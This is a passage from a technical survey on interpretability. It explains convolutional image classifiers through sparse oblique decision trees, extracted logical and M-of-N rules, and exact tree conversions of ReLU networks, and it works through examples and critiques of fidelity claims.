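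This loss does not require a single peak, so a group can represent a part of any shape or a region such as the sky. Shen and colleagues applied it to VGG networks and to networks with skip connections (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two DenseNets). In one comparison, they used the conv4_3 layer of VGG-16 instead of the last convolutional layer.

They trained classifiers and did not build trees, but a tree built on such filters could address two of the earlier problems. With a group for the sky, an explanation could include how much the sky contributed to "airplane". They used 5 to 16 groups, so people would have far fewer names to assign than with 512 separate filters. The step that reduces each map to one number would need replacing, because it relies on each filter having a single peak.

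The tree would still need the network's gradient, and the network would still need retraining. Explanatory graphs, which the same survey describes, avoid the retraining by separating the part patterns within an existing network's filters. Hada and colleagues avoid both requirements by fitting a tree to an existing network's activations.

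## Replacing the classifier after a convolutional layer with a sparse tree

Hada and colleagues cut a trained network after its last convolutional layer, leave F unchanged, and fit a tree to replace M, which here is the fully connected layers. The tree's nodes are oblique, but a penalty during training sets most of their weights to 0. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán use the same method with a modified penalty.

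Hada and colleagues fit the tree to the true labels rather than the network's outputs. This choice matters more in the later work, because the network there misclassifies roughly 4% of its training images. On those images, a tree fitted to the labels would be trained to predict different classes from the network it is meant to explain.

### Training all the nodes together

CART (classification and regression trees), the standard algorithm for decision trees, grows a tree from the root down. At each node it picks the test that best separates the classes, and it never revises an earlier one. This works poorly for oblique nodes because the measure of separation jumps whenever an image crosses the split, which makes good weights hard to find.

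Both groups use Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO) instead, which comes from Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees* (2018). TAO starts with a complete tree, often with random weights, and improves its nodes repeatedly. It tries to minimise

E = Σ L(yₙ, T(zₙ)) + λ Σ ‖wᵢ‖₁.

The first sum adds up the loss L between the target class yₙ and the tree's prediction over all training images. The second adds up ‖wᵢ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of node i's weights, over all decision nodes. This L1 penalty tends to make weights exactly 0 instead of just small, and a larger λ gives a sparser tree.

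Each image follows one path through the tree, so it reaches at most one node at each depth. If the rest of the tree stays fixed, changing one node at depth 3 doesn't affect images that pass through another node at that depth. TAO can therefore optimise each node at a given depth separately. It starts at the deepest level, works up to the root and then repeats. Hada and colleagues ran 40 such passes.

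At a leaf, the best label is the most common class among the images that reach it. At a decision node, TAO holds the subtrees below fixed, so it can check which class each image would get on the left and on the right. If only one direction gives the correct class, that direction becomes the image's target. If both or neither do, TAO ignores the image because the node can't affect whether it is classified correctly. Each decision node therefore only has to learn a choice between left and right, even when there are many classes.

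Even this simpler problem is NP-hard for an oblique node, so no efficient exact method is known. TAO approximates it with logistic regression plus the L1 penalty. Logistic regression also discourages shrinking all of a node's weights and its constant by the same factor, because this makes the predictions less certain and raises the loss. If only the number of errors counted, such shrinking could reduce the penalty almost to zero without changing any decision.

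### One node update

Suppose five images reach a decision node. Its left child is a leaf that predicts "sneaker", and its right child is another decision node that predicts "bag" if z₂ is at least 3 and "sandal" otherwise.

| Image | z₁ | z₂ | True class | Class if sent left | Class if sent right | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | sneaker | sneaker | bag | left |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | sneaker | sneaker | sandal | left |
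| 3 | 4 | 4 | bag | sneaker | bag | right |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | sandal | sneaker | sandal | right |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | bag | sneaker | sandal | none |

The node currently sends an image right if z₂ − 2 is at least 0. Images 1 and 3 go right and the others go left, so the tree classifies only images 2 and 3 correctly.

TAO drops image 5 and looks for a test that sends images 1 and 2 left and images 3 and 4 right. The test z₁ − 3 does this. The logistic loss over the four images falls from 3.88 to 0.88, and the L1 penalty stays the same because each test has a single weight of 1. The tree now classifies four of the five images correctly.

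The update also changes which images other nodes are fitted to. Image 1 no longer reaches the right child, so on the next pass TAO refits that child to images 3 and 4 only. If the child's new test would classify image 5 as a bag, image 5 gets the target "right" and is included in the update after that.

The penalty makes pruning possible because it can set all of a node's weights to 0. The node then sends every image the same way, which leaves its other branch empty. TAO removes empty branches only after the last pass, since images might reach them again before then. It also replaces any subtree whose images all belong to one class with a leaf. This pruning shrank one of Hada and colleagues' trees from 127 nodes to 39.

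TAO stops when it can't improve any single level of the tree while the others stay fixed, so it may not find the best possible tree. Hada and colleagues trained trees from five random starting points and got very similar results, but they acknowledge that the same network could give quite different trees.

### Choosing where the weights go

With the original penalty, nodes near the root keep far more weights than nodes near the leaves. The root handles every training image, so its total loss is large compared with its penalty. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán correct for this by multiplying each node's penalty by Nᵢ^α, where Nᵢ is the number of training images that reach node i. If one divides the node's problem by Nᵢ, it becomes

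average loss + λ · Nᵢ^(α−1) · ‖wᵢ‖₁.

With α = 0, as in the original method, the effective penalty at a root with 60,000 images is a tenth of the penalty at a node with 6,000. With α = 1 the two penalties are equal, and with α = 2 the root's penalty is ten times as large.

The number of images at a node, Nᵢ, depends on the weights of the nodes above it. TAO holds those nodes fixed while it updates the one below, so Nᵢ is constant in each update and doesn't make the new objective much harder to minimise.

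Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán compared settings on Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey photos of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes:

| λ | α | Non-zero weights at the root | Non-zero weights in the tree | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.25 | 341 | 1,701 | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 253 | 1,606 | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 122 | 1,298 | 5.4% | 11.7% |

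The tree with the sparsest root is also the sparsest overall and has the lowest test error. Much smaller trees seem possible too, since at λ = 1 the number of non-zero weights falls from around 5,000 with α = −1 to 220 with α = 0.6. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán say the test error is generally similar for α up to 0.5, so the tree with 220 weights is just outside that range.

### Results on Fashion MNIST

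The features come from LeNet-5, a small convolutional network whose last convolutional layer produces 16 maps of 5×5 cells, or 400 activations.

| Classifier on the 400 activations | Size | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5's fully connected layers | 59,134 weights | about 1 point below the oblique tree |
| Sparse oblique tree (TAO) | 12 leaves, 1,298 non-zero weights | 11.7% |
| Axis-aligned tree (TAO) | 4,400 nodes | 21.8% |
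| Axis-aligned tree (CART) | 5,567 nodes | 23.4% |

Most of the improvement over CART comes from the oblique nodes. TAO lowers the error of an axis-aligned tree by only 1.6 points, and letting nodes use weighted sums lowers it by another 10.

The oblique tree as a whole is far easier to survey than one with 5,567 nodes, but the explanation of a single prediction isn't shorter. An image of a sandal passes through three nodes with 122, 143 and 148 non-zero weights, so its path contains 413 weighted terms, though some activations appear more than once. The CART tree has a depth of 31, so each path has at most 31 tests, each of a single activation.

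The root separates shoes and bags from clothes, but it sends many dresses to the side with the shoes and bags. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán describe the split as almost perfect with minor errors for dresses, which understates the errors. A leaf for "dress" on that side receives 1,658 training images, and the training set has only 6,000 dresses. The tree still classifies most of these images correctly, but a user who named the root "clothes or accessories" would be wrong about many dresses.

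The number of weights at a node gives some idea of how hard a distinction is. The tree uses 32 activations to tell sneakers from the few bags that reach the same node, and 193 to tell coats from shirts.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also present the hybrid of F and the tree as a much faster substitute for the network. But with LeNet-5's usual layer sizes, the fully connected layers account for only about 14% of the multiplications, and the hybrid still has to do the rest.

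### Mapping a node back to the image

A list of 32 activations means little to a user. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore draw a density map for each node, which shows the parts of the image that can affect its decision. The density at pixel p is

D(p) = Σ |w_f| · r_f(p),

where the sum runs over all activations f, and r_f(p) is 1 if p lies in the receptive field of f and 0 otherwise.

The root of the toy tree has a weight of 1 on both z₃ and z₆, whose receptive fields are the lower-left and upper-right 4×4 patches, respectively. The density is 2 in the four central pixels, where the patches overlap, 1 in the other 24 pixels they cover, and 0 in the remaining eight.

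The density at the node that separates sneakers from bags is highest at the top left of the image, where a bag has a corner and a shoe leaves empty space. At the node that separates trousers from T-shirts, it is highest in the middle, around the gap between the trouser legs. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán tested the sneaker-bag map on an oddly shaped bag that both the tree and the network had classified as a sneaker. After they drew in the missing corner, both models classified it as a bag. This result supports the map, but it comes from one image, and they don't describe comparable edits to other parts of the picture.

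The toy example also shows that the maps are biased towards the centre. Its density is highest there only because receptive fields overlap. In LeNet-5, each of the 400 activations has a receptive field of up to 16×16 pixels in a 28×28 image. A pixel in the centre falls within the fields of 16 of the 25 positions in each feature map, but a corner pixel falls within only one. A node with equal weights on all 400 activations would therefore appear to concentrate on the centre, so the map for trousers is weak evidence. The map for bags is more convincing because its peak is away from the centre. Dividing each map by the map of a node with equal weights would largely remove the bias.

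The maps also don't show what pattern an activation responds to within its receptive field. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán call them much more objective than saliency maps, which is fair in that they follow directly from the weights. But unlike a saliency map, a node's density map is the same for every image. The extended version of their conference paper, which they submitted to a journal, includes the maps for the whole tree.

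### A larger network with sixteen classes

Hada and colleagues had already applied the method to VGG16, fine-tuned on 16 ImageNet classes. With images reduced to 64×64 pixels, the last convolutional layer gives 8,192 activations. The dataset had 1,000 training and 200 test images per class.

| Classifier on the 8,192 activations | Activations used | Nodes | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
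| VGG16's fully connected layers | 8,192 | – | 0.20% | 6.79% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 0.01 | 4,423 | 51 | 0.00% | 7.63% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 1 | 1,366 | 39 | 0.00% | 7.91% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 33 | 408 | 31 | 1.79% | 9.56% |
| CART tree | 619 | 1,381 | 1.97% | 21.24% |
| Linear classifier, no penalty | 8,192 | – | 0.52% | 8.04% |

They chose the tree with λ = 1 to explain the network. Given the two test errors, its fidelity must be between 85.3% and 98.9%. Their plots of the two models' predictions suggest it is near the top of that range.

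*Faithful to What?* warns that a model can imitate a network closely and still miss whatever makes the network better than simpler models. VGG16's fully connected layers beat the linear classifier by 1.25 points, while the tree beats it by only 0.13 points, or about four of the 3,200 test images. The tree therefore reproduces very little of what the fully connected layers add. It can still show which activations are useful for each class, but the convolutional layers had already made the classes almost linearly separable.

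The tree with λ = 33 has exactly one leaf per class, and its groups seem to reflect surroundings more than kinds of object. Container ships and speedboats share a subtree with killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs, while school buses, fire engines and sports cars are grouped with the two kinds of aircraft. Goldfish, which the training photos show in bowls, are separate from everything else. Hada and colleagues infer that the network might misclassify an eagle standing on a road. They didn't test this, and the class groups alone can't show whether it is true, but someone could check by changing the background.

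### Removing features from the original network

To find out whether the network depends on the same activations as the tree, Hada and colleagues use the tree to design masks and apply them to the network.

ReLU outputs are never negative, and the constants b in these trees are close to 0. Zeroing every activation with a positive weight at a node keeps w·z from exceeding 0, so the tree sends every image left. If a node has the weights (2, −1, 0) and an image has the activations (3, 2, 5), the sum is 4 and the image goes right. With the first activation set to 0, the sum is −2 and the image goes left. A mask for one class combines the masks for every node on the path to its leaf. Hada and colleagues also add a small positive amount to the activations that favour the chosen branch, in case all of them are 0.

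The masks are guaranteed to work in the tree but not in the network, where the fully connected layers could respond differently to the masked activations. In the network, masks meant to turn every prediction into one chosen class worked for all 16 classes and needed to control only about 200 of the 8,192 activations. Masks meant to prevent one class from being predicted worked better for some classes than for others. Masks meant to turn one class into its neighbour in the tree mostly worked, though the network assigned a few images to unrelated classes.

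One mask makes the network classify every image as a goldfish, and another makes it classify every image as a lion. Zeroing activations can change predictions by giving the network inputs unlike any it saw in training, but random damage of this kind wouldn't produce such consistent results. Masks based on the CART tree or on a sparse linear classifier failed, even though the linear classifier was reasonably accurate, with a test error of 9.84%.

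The added amounts make the result harder to interpret. Hada and colleagues point out that in the tree, replacing z with these amounts alone would still give the chosen class. If the same is partly true of the network, the masks show that some activations are enough to produce a class, but not that the network normally depends on the ones set to 0. Separate results for zeroing alone would settle this.

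The opposite test keeps a few activations and removes the rest. When Hada and colleagues kept only the 1,366 activations that their tree used, VGG16 classified about as well as before. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán kept only the activations with non-zero weights at a single node, and LeNet-5 could then recognise only some specific classes. Their conclusion that small groups of neurons are "entirely responsible" for particular classes goes too far, because the test shows that a group is sufficient but other activations may carry the same information.

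*Neurosymbolic Learning With Random Forest* (Barnišin and Popelínský, 2025) provides some evidence for that kind of redundancy. Barnišin and Popelínský trained random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, on activations from GoogLeNet. A random 1 to 10% of a layer's activations was often enough to match the accuracy of the whole layer. They retrained the forest for every subset, whereas VGG16's fully connected layers were not retrained after masking, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a random set of 1,366 activations would be a useful control for the VGG16 test.

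### When two features are correlated

Suppose a network labels an image "vehicle" if a wheel activation u is at least 2, and "animal" otherwise. A road activation v is almost always high when u is high. The tree tests v instead, with a threshold of 4.

| Images | u (wheels) | v (road) | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 vehicles on roads | 4 | 8 | vehicle | vehicle |
| 2 vehicles indoors | 4 | 0 | vehicle | animal |
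| 48 animals | 0 | 0 | animal | animal |

Fidelity is 98%. Setting v to 0 in both models doesn't change the network's predictions but makes the tree classify every image as an animal, so agreement falls to 48%. Setting u to 0 instead makes the network classify every image as an animal but doesn't change the tree's predictions, and agreement is 50%.

The L1 penalty can cause this kind of substitution. The road activation is twice as large as the wheel activation, so half the weight on it separates the two groups by the same margin. With a large enough λ, the reduction in the penalty outweighs the two errors.

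*How do I fool you?* (2019) points out that when features are correlated, an explanation can reach even perfect fidelity while using entirely different features from the model it explains. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. A variable such as race can be important in a model built to explain COMPAS without being important in COMPAS itself.

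The masks would reveal the substitution in the example, because the tree's mask for turning every image into an animal would set v to 0 and the network would still predict "vehicle". The masks' success on VGG16 is therefore good evidence against a complete mismatch of this kind, though the doubt about the added amounts still applies.

Keeping only the tree's features is a weaker check than removing them. Suppose the network tests whether u + v is at least 2, and the tree uses only v. If we keep v and remove u, the network still recognises all 50 vehicles on roads, so the tree appears to have found what the network uses. But if we remove v and keep u, the wheel feature, the network recognises all 52 vehicles, including the two indoors. Wheels alone are therefore enough, which the first check would have missed.

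### A tree on an untrained network

Random filters are as useful a comparison for trees as they are for linear probes. One could give F random weights, fit a control tree to its activations and the true labels, and compare the control with the original tree. If the control had a similar error with similarly few weights, the original tree's accuracy and small size would be poor evidence about what the network had learned. If the control was much less accurate or needed many more weights, training must have made the features more useful for a tree.

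On MNIST, the comparison could be close. Hada and colleagues' tree for a trained LeNet-5 has 27 nodes and a test error of 1.67%, compared with 0.61% for the network. The linear classifier that Alain and Bengio trained on random convolutional features had an error of about 2%. The networks and classifiers differ, but an accurate tree on MNIST doesn't by itself show that the filters learned anything.

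*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) includes an untrained-network control, though for linear probes that predicted chemical properties from the activations of a network that designs molecules. An untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained network's score on every property, and for drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so the probe scores didn't reflect what training achieved.

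Neither Hada and colleagues nor Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán fitted a tree to an untrained network. In the closest experiment, Hada and colleagues used a rotation to mix the VGG16 activations, as Bau and colleagues had done at conv5. At λ = 1, the tree had the same test error as before the rotation, 7.91%, but used all 8,192 features. At λ = 45, it used 335 features and its error rose to 11.34%, compared with 9.56% for the tree that used 408 of the original activations.

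They conclude that training led VGG16 to encode each class in a small group of features. The rotation shows that a sparse tree works better on the original activations than on mixtures of them. But even in an untrained convolutional network, each activation belongs to one filter and one place in the image, and a rotation would destroy that structure too. Measuring how much of the advantage comes from training would require fitting a tree to untrained features.

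### Earlier layers and larger problems

All these experiments cut the network at the last convolutional layer. Barnišin and Popelínský also tried earlier layers, using GoogLeNet after fine-tuning it on 10,000 images. These are the accuracies of their random forests:

| Input to the forest | Activations | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | – | 84.9% | 16.2% |
| Second pooling layer | 150,528 | 86.0% | – |
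| Third pooling layer | 94,080 | 88.0% | – |
| Fourth pooling layer | 40,768 | 90.0% | 21.0% |
| Penultimate features | 1,024 | 90.5% | 33.0% |
| *GoogLeNet itself* | – | 88.7% | 32.8% |

Using features from the fourth pooling layer instead of the penultimate layer lowers accuracy by half a point on Fashion MNIST and by 12 points on CIFAR-100, where the accuracy is then closer to that of a forest on raw pixels. Success on Fashion MNIST is therefore weak evidence about whether an early cut would work on a harder dataset. Each forest has 100 trees with depths of up to 20, so nobody could read it as an explanation, and Barnišin and Popelínský didn't try to extract explanations from the forests.

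Similarly, in *ERIC* (2020), which extracts rules from VGG16, accuracy and fidelity generally rise as the rules come from later layers. In *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019), however, the most accurate trees for ResNet50 came from layer 3. One shallow tree for that layer reached 91% accuracy on a small set of natural images.

Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, built a tree for every hidden layer, but in fully connected networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They recorded only whether each neuron was on (above 0) or off, and trained an ordinary CART tree on these patterns. Nearly every training image had its own pattern in the first layer of a network with 100 neurons per layer. Each class had only one or two patterns by the last layers of the deeper networks, so a tree for a late layer has far fewer patterns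 to sort.

Recording only whether each neuron is on or off discards information that the network may need. In a network with 20 neurons per layer, four images of the digit 5 had the same on/off pattern at the fifth layer as 3,221 images of the digit 3. No tree that uses only these patterns could separate those 5s from the 3s, but an oblique tree could still use the strength of each activation.

Nobody has shown that sparse oblique trees stay readable at the scale of a full ImageNet classifier. The experiments above had 10 or 16 classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a tree needs at least 999 decision nodes, and the last convolutional layer of a full-size VGG-16 has 100,352 activations instead of 8,192. If each node used about as many weights as in the Fashion MNIST tree, the whole tree would have over 100,000 weights.

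Training F together with the tree might help, because the filters could adapt to give each node fewer and clearer inputs. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán list this as future work. They don't consider its absence a limitation when the aim is to understand an existing network, and they are right, because retraining F would change the network being explained.

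## Tracing decisions back through several convolutional layers

A sparse tree on the last convolutional layer can pick out the 32 activations that separate sneakers from bags, but it doesn't explain what makes those activations high. The obvious next step is to explain each activation using the layer before it, and repeat this layer by layer towards the pixels. Each extra layer makes the explanation longer or less accurate, usually both, and the methods differ mainly in which of these they allow.

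### Filters as true-or-false statements

*ERIC*, a system by Joe Townsend and colleagues, treats each filter as a statement that is true or false of an image by reducing the filter's whole feature map to "on" or "off". It then learns a decision tree that predicts whether a filter is on from the on/off values in the previous layer. ERIC converts the trees into logical rules and combines them into one program that predicts the image's class.

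For a classifier of road scenes, part of such a program might look like this:

- the image is a street if "building" is on and "kerb" is on;
- "building" is on if "window" is on and "leaf" is off;
- "kerb" is on if "long edge" is on and "grey" is on.

Substituting the last two rules into the first gives a rule for "street" that depends only on the earlier layer: window, no leaf, long edge and grey. These names are invented. Each statement in the extracted program stands for one filter, so a person still has to name the filter by looking at the images that activate it.

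Townsend and colleagues tested the method on VGG16 with road scenes from the Places365 dataset, and extended the program from the thirteenth and last convolutional layer back to the eighth. As they covered more layers, accuracy dropped and the program grew exponentially. For example, if every rule mentions five filters, tracing a class back involves 5 mentions of filters in the thirteenth layer, 25 in the twelfth, and 15,625 in the eighth. Many of those mentions must repeat the same filters, since each of these layers has only 512, but a user might still have hundreds of rules to read per layer.

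*ERIC* attributes the loss of accuracy to chaining and to the on/off step, which does more damage in lower layers. The toy network shows why losing position matters. Its filter A responds to vertical strokes and filter B to horizontal ones, so the on/off values identify all three classes: only A is on for a vertical bar, only B for a horizontal bar, and both for a cross. But an L and a T also turn on both filters, so no rule over these two values could tell an L from a cross, even though their feature maps differ. In a late layer, knowing that there is a wheel somewhere is often enough to classify a photo, but in an early layer, knowing that there is a vertical edge somewhere helps little because nearly every photo has one.

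One way to shorten the rules is to change the network. In *Elite BackProp*, Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi train it so that each class relies on a small set of filters that activate rarely but strongly. They report more compact rules with no loss of accuracy. As with the part filters of Zhang and colleagues, the rules then describe the retrained network, not the original.

NeSyFOLD, a later framework, also treats each filter as either on or off, but it uses only the filters of the last convolutional layer and learns rules that predict the class directly from them. In reported experiments, it achieves higher accuracy and fidelity than *ERIC* with a much smaller set of rules, and training with Elite BackProp shrinks the set further. These gains are limited to the single step from filters to class. Like a sparse tree, NeSyFOLD leaves the earlier layers unexplained.

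### Rules that count their conditions

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) describes neurons with M-of-N rules, which are true if at least M of their N conditions hold. These suit neurons better than ordinary rules, which require every condition to hold, because many different input patterns can activate the same neuron. For example, the rule "at least 2 of whiskers, fur, and no wheels" is true of a cat whose whiskers are out of sight. An M-of-N rule works as a simple neuron with equal weights and a threshold of M.

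Activations are numbers, so each condition needs a splitting value at or above which a neuron counts as on. Odense and d'Avila Garcez choose it by information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the label. Suppose a network labels four images "dog" and four "truck", and a neuron's activations are 5, 4, 3 and 1 for the dogs and 2, 2, 0 and 0 for the trucks. Before any split, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A splitting value of 3 separates three dogs from the remaining dog and the four trucks, which lowers the average uncertainty to 0.45 bits. A value of 1 lowers it only to 0.69 bits, so 3 is the better choice.

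That determines when the target neuron counts as on. Each of its inputs then gets the splitting value that gives the most information about whether the target is on, so the same input neuron can have different splitting values in the rules for different targets. This makes each rule as accurate as possible, but the rules can't be chained together because "filter 7 is on" can mean different things in different rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez note that a chain would need one splitting value per neuron, but they don't build one. They measure each layer using the network's own activations as inputs, so their results don't include errors carried over from earlier rules.

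A convolutional filter has one neuron for every position, but the rule used for the whole filter describes only the most informative one. In the first layer of a network trained on Fashion MNIST, that neuron takes its input from a 5×5 patch near the top of the image, and its best split has an information gain of 0.015. With ten equally common classes, this removes less than 1% of the uncertainty about the class. The rule may describe the neuron well, but a user who knows whether the neuron is on learns almost nothing about the prediction.

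To find the rule, the algorithm sorts the inputs by the size of their weights, negates those with negative weights, and tries every M for the first N inputs, for every N. It picks the rule with the lowest value of

L = E + βC,

where E is the share of examples on which rule and network disagree, C is the rule's complexity and β sets how much complexity costs. Complexity depends on the length of the rule when someone writes out every combination that satisfies it. An M-of-N rule has "N choose M" combinations of M conditions each. C is the logarithm of that total, divided by the logarithm for the longest possible rule on the same inputs.

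Three rules for the Fashion MNIST neuron show the trade-off. (The lengths and complexities follow from the formula with 25 inputs.)

| Rule | Conditions when written out | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.14 | 4.3% |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 13% |

Of these three rules, the longest has the lowest loss if β is below about 0.05, and the single condition has the lowest if β is above about 0.63. The paper gives the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%. These must be fractions with a stray percent sign, because elsewhere the text gives an error of 0.013% where the table gives an accuracy of 98.7%.

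### Which layers have short, accurate rules

Odense and d'Avila Garcez then compared the layers of small networks trained on MNIST. Each network had two convolutional layers with 16 and 8 filters, a fully connected layer of 128 units and a final layer. Whether the networks used ReLUs or tanh (a smooth activation function that levels off at −1 and 1), only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. Their average complexity was 0.087 and their error was 1.3%. The fully connected layer was much harder to describe than either convolutional layer.

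The convolutional layers fell in between. For the second one, the paper compares the tanh network with a network whose first three layers learned to reconstruct their input instead of classifying it (an autoencoder):

| Network | Longer rules | Shorter rules |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 6.6% error at complexity 0.18 | 8.4% error at 0.048 |
| autoencoder | 6.1% error at complexity 0.144 | 9.6% error at 0.053 |

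A filter in this layer has 144 inputs, so a complexity of 0.05 corresponds roughly to a 3-of-8 rule and 0.144 to an 8-of-22 rule. A person could read either rule, but going from 8 conditions to 22 removes only about a third of the autoencoder's errors. Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that some hidden units have no accurate rule at any complexity.

They suggest that these units have many inputs that are each too weak to be included in a rule but together change the result. The form of the rule is probably another cause. Suppose a neuron is on if 2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ is at least 2, where each q is 0 or 1. It is then on if q₁ is 1, or if q₂ and q₃ both are. No M-of-N rule matches this, since "1 of q₁" misses the case where only q₂ and q₃ are 1, while "2 of all three" misses the case where only q₁ is. An oblique node, which tests a weighted sum, matches it exactly by giving q₁ twice the weight of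 the others. The result is therefore stronger evidence against M-of-N rules than against trees that use weighted sums.

The search method seems to matter less. On small networks trained on tables of data, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their rules with those from CORELS, an algorithm that finds optimal rule lists. In the first layer of a network that rates cars, their rules matched the network 90.3% of the time and the CORELS rules 93.4%, at similar complexity. In the second layer, the figures were 98.4% and 99.05%. If image networks behave the same way, an optimal search would improve the match by a few percentage points at most. Nobody can check this directly, because CORELS ran out of memory on a network with only 25 hidden units.

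The final layer remains the success story, and it held up on two more datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity, no penalty | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Fashion MNIST | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Olivetti Faces | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.024 |

This is discouraging for extending trees to the intermediate layers, because the layer with the best rules is the final one, which neural-backed trees already replace. However, the final layer on top of the autoencoder had no accurate rules of any length. Training the network to classify apparently arranges its last features so that a few of them are enough to determine each class.

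One small experiment also shows that rules can match a network almost perfectly on ordinary images and still disagree with it on many adversarial ones. Odense and d'Avila Garcez made 1,000 adversarial images from MNIST, all of which the network misclassified. Their most complex final-layer rules classified 376 of them correctly. The rules were therefore more accurate than the network on these images, but less faithful as an explanation of it, since they must have disagreed with it on at least 37.6% of them.

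### What a chain of rules can guarantee

Suppose an explanation has three steps: from an early layer to a middle layer, from the middle layer to the last convolutional layer, and from there to the class. Given the network's true activations, each step matches the network on 95% of images. The full chain can be wrong only on images where at least one step is wrong. In the worst case, the three steps fail on different images, for a total of 15%, so the chain is guaranteed to match the network on only 85% of images. If the failures are independent, it matches on at least 0.95³ ≈ 85.7%.

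| Steps at 95% each | Guaranteed agreement | Agreement if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 85% | 86% |
| 6 | 70% | 74% |
| 14 | 30% | 49% |

Tracing a decision through all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, plus one step to the class, would take fourteen steps. Even if each step seems very accurate on its own, a chain this long could disagree with the network on most images.

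The 95% also has to hold for all of a step's outputs together. If a class rule depends on five filters, and separate rules predict each of them correctly on 95% of images, all five predictions are guaranteed to be right together on only 75% of images. Odense and d'Avila Garcez report average errors for single neurons, so a chain built from their rules would start with this weaker kind of guarantee.

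Real chains can do better than these figures because some errors don't change the result. A 2-of-3 rule whose conditions are all true still gives the right answer after one mistake, and two mistakes can cancel each other out. How often this happens depends on the network, so finding out requires running the whole chain and counting.

Another option is to fit each step to the output of the previous rules instead of the network's own activations. Later rules can then learn to correct earlier ones, which may raise the final agreement. But the rule for "kerb" would then contain corrections for mistakes in "grey" that the network never made. The program would predict the network's answers better but describe its middle layers less accurately, and final fidelity would not measure that loss of accuracy.

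*Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules* has a more modest aim. It describes finding groups of neurons that jointly encode a concept, and learning how information travels between layers, as an unsolved problem. Its rules connect sets of neurons in different layers and tolerate some noise. They describe patterns in the activations and don't have to combine into a prediction, so a missing rule makes the description incomplete but doesn't cause an error in the output.

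### Writing the network as an exact tree

A ReLU network can be converted into a decision tree without any approximation. Each ReLU is either on or off, which gives a yes-or-no test, and once all the answers are known, the network's output is one weighted sum of the pixels. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, builds the tree by testing one ReLU per level and giving each leaf its own weighted sum. The method also works with convolutions, skip connections and normalisation. The cut layer is then the image itself, and the tree's fidelity to the network is 100%.

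A network with two pixels and three ReLUs is enough to see how the branches multiply. It detects an edge, meaning that one pixel is at least somewhat brighter than the other:

a = max(0, x − y), b = max(0, y − x), c = max(0, a + b − 0.5).

The tree asks whether a is on, then b, then c. Since a and b depend on the pixels, so does the test for c, and it differs from branch to branch:

| a on? | b on? | Test for c | Can this happen? |
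|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | x − y − 0.5 > 0 | yes |
| no | yes | y − x − 0.5 > 0 | yes |
| yes | yes | −0.5 > 0 | no |
| no | no | −0.5 > 0 | only if x = y, and c is then off |

Each ReLU doubles the number of leaves, so three ReLUs give eight. Three of these leaves have contradictory conditions, so no image can reach them. Removing them leaves five and doesn't change any prediction.

Even this small tree is arguably harder to understand than the network. The network has a single neuron c that fires if the contrast is above 0.5. In the tree, c becomes several different tests in different branches, and a reader has to notice that they all come from one neuron. A convolutional network reuses its weights far more, at every position in the image, and the exact tree loses all of that structure. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) trains networks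 in order to obtain oblique trees, because M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves. Twenty neurons can represent about a million leaves, so even a small network can have a very large tree.

Aytekin gives one example in which the tree helps. A small network learned to compute x² from x, and its tree shrank from 16 leaves to 5, each with a straight line. The tree's breakpoints, at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, show that the network did not learn the symmetry of the curve. The tree also shows that the network outputs 0.64 at x = 1 instead of 1. But every test in this tree reduces to a threshold on x because the network has a single input, whereas a test on an image involves a weighted sum of many pixels.

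The toy network for bars and crosses distinguishes only three shapes, but its 2 filters with 16 positions each give 32 ReLUs and up to 4.3 billion combinations before pooling. Aytekin points out that a first layer with 64 filters gives at least 2⁶⁴ branches. The number is much higher for a convolutional layer, because each filter adds a separate decision at every position. The first layer of VGG-16 applies 64 filters at 224 × 224 positions, so a path would need 3,211,264 tests before reaching the second layer. VGG-16's convolutional layers have about 13.5 million ReLUs in total, and max pooling adds comparisons to find the largest value in each block.

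Cutting away branches can't make the tree readable, because even a single remaining path would have over 13 million tests. Aytekin criticizes neural-backed trees for helping people judge whether a decision is good without giving its complete logic. The exact tree gives that logic, but in a form no person could work through.

### Building only the branches that images reach

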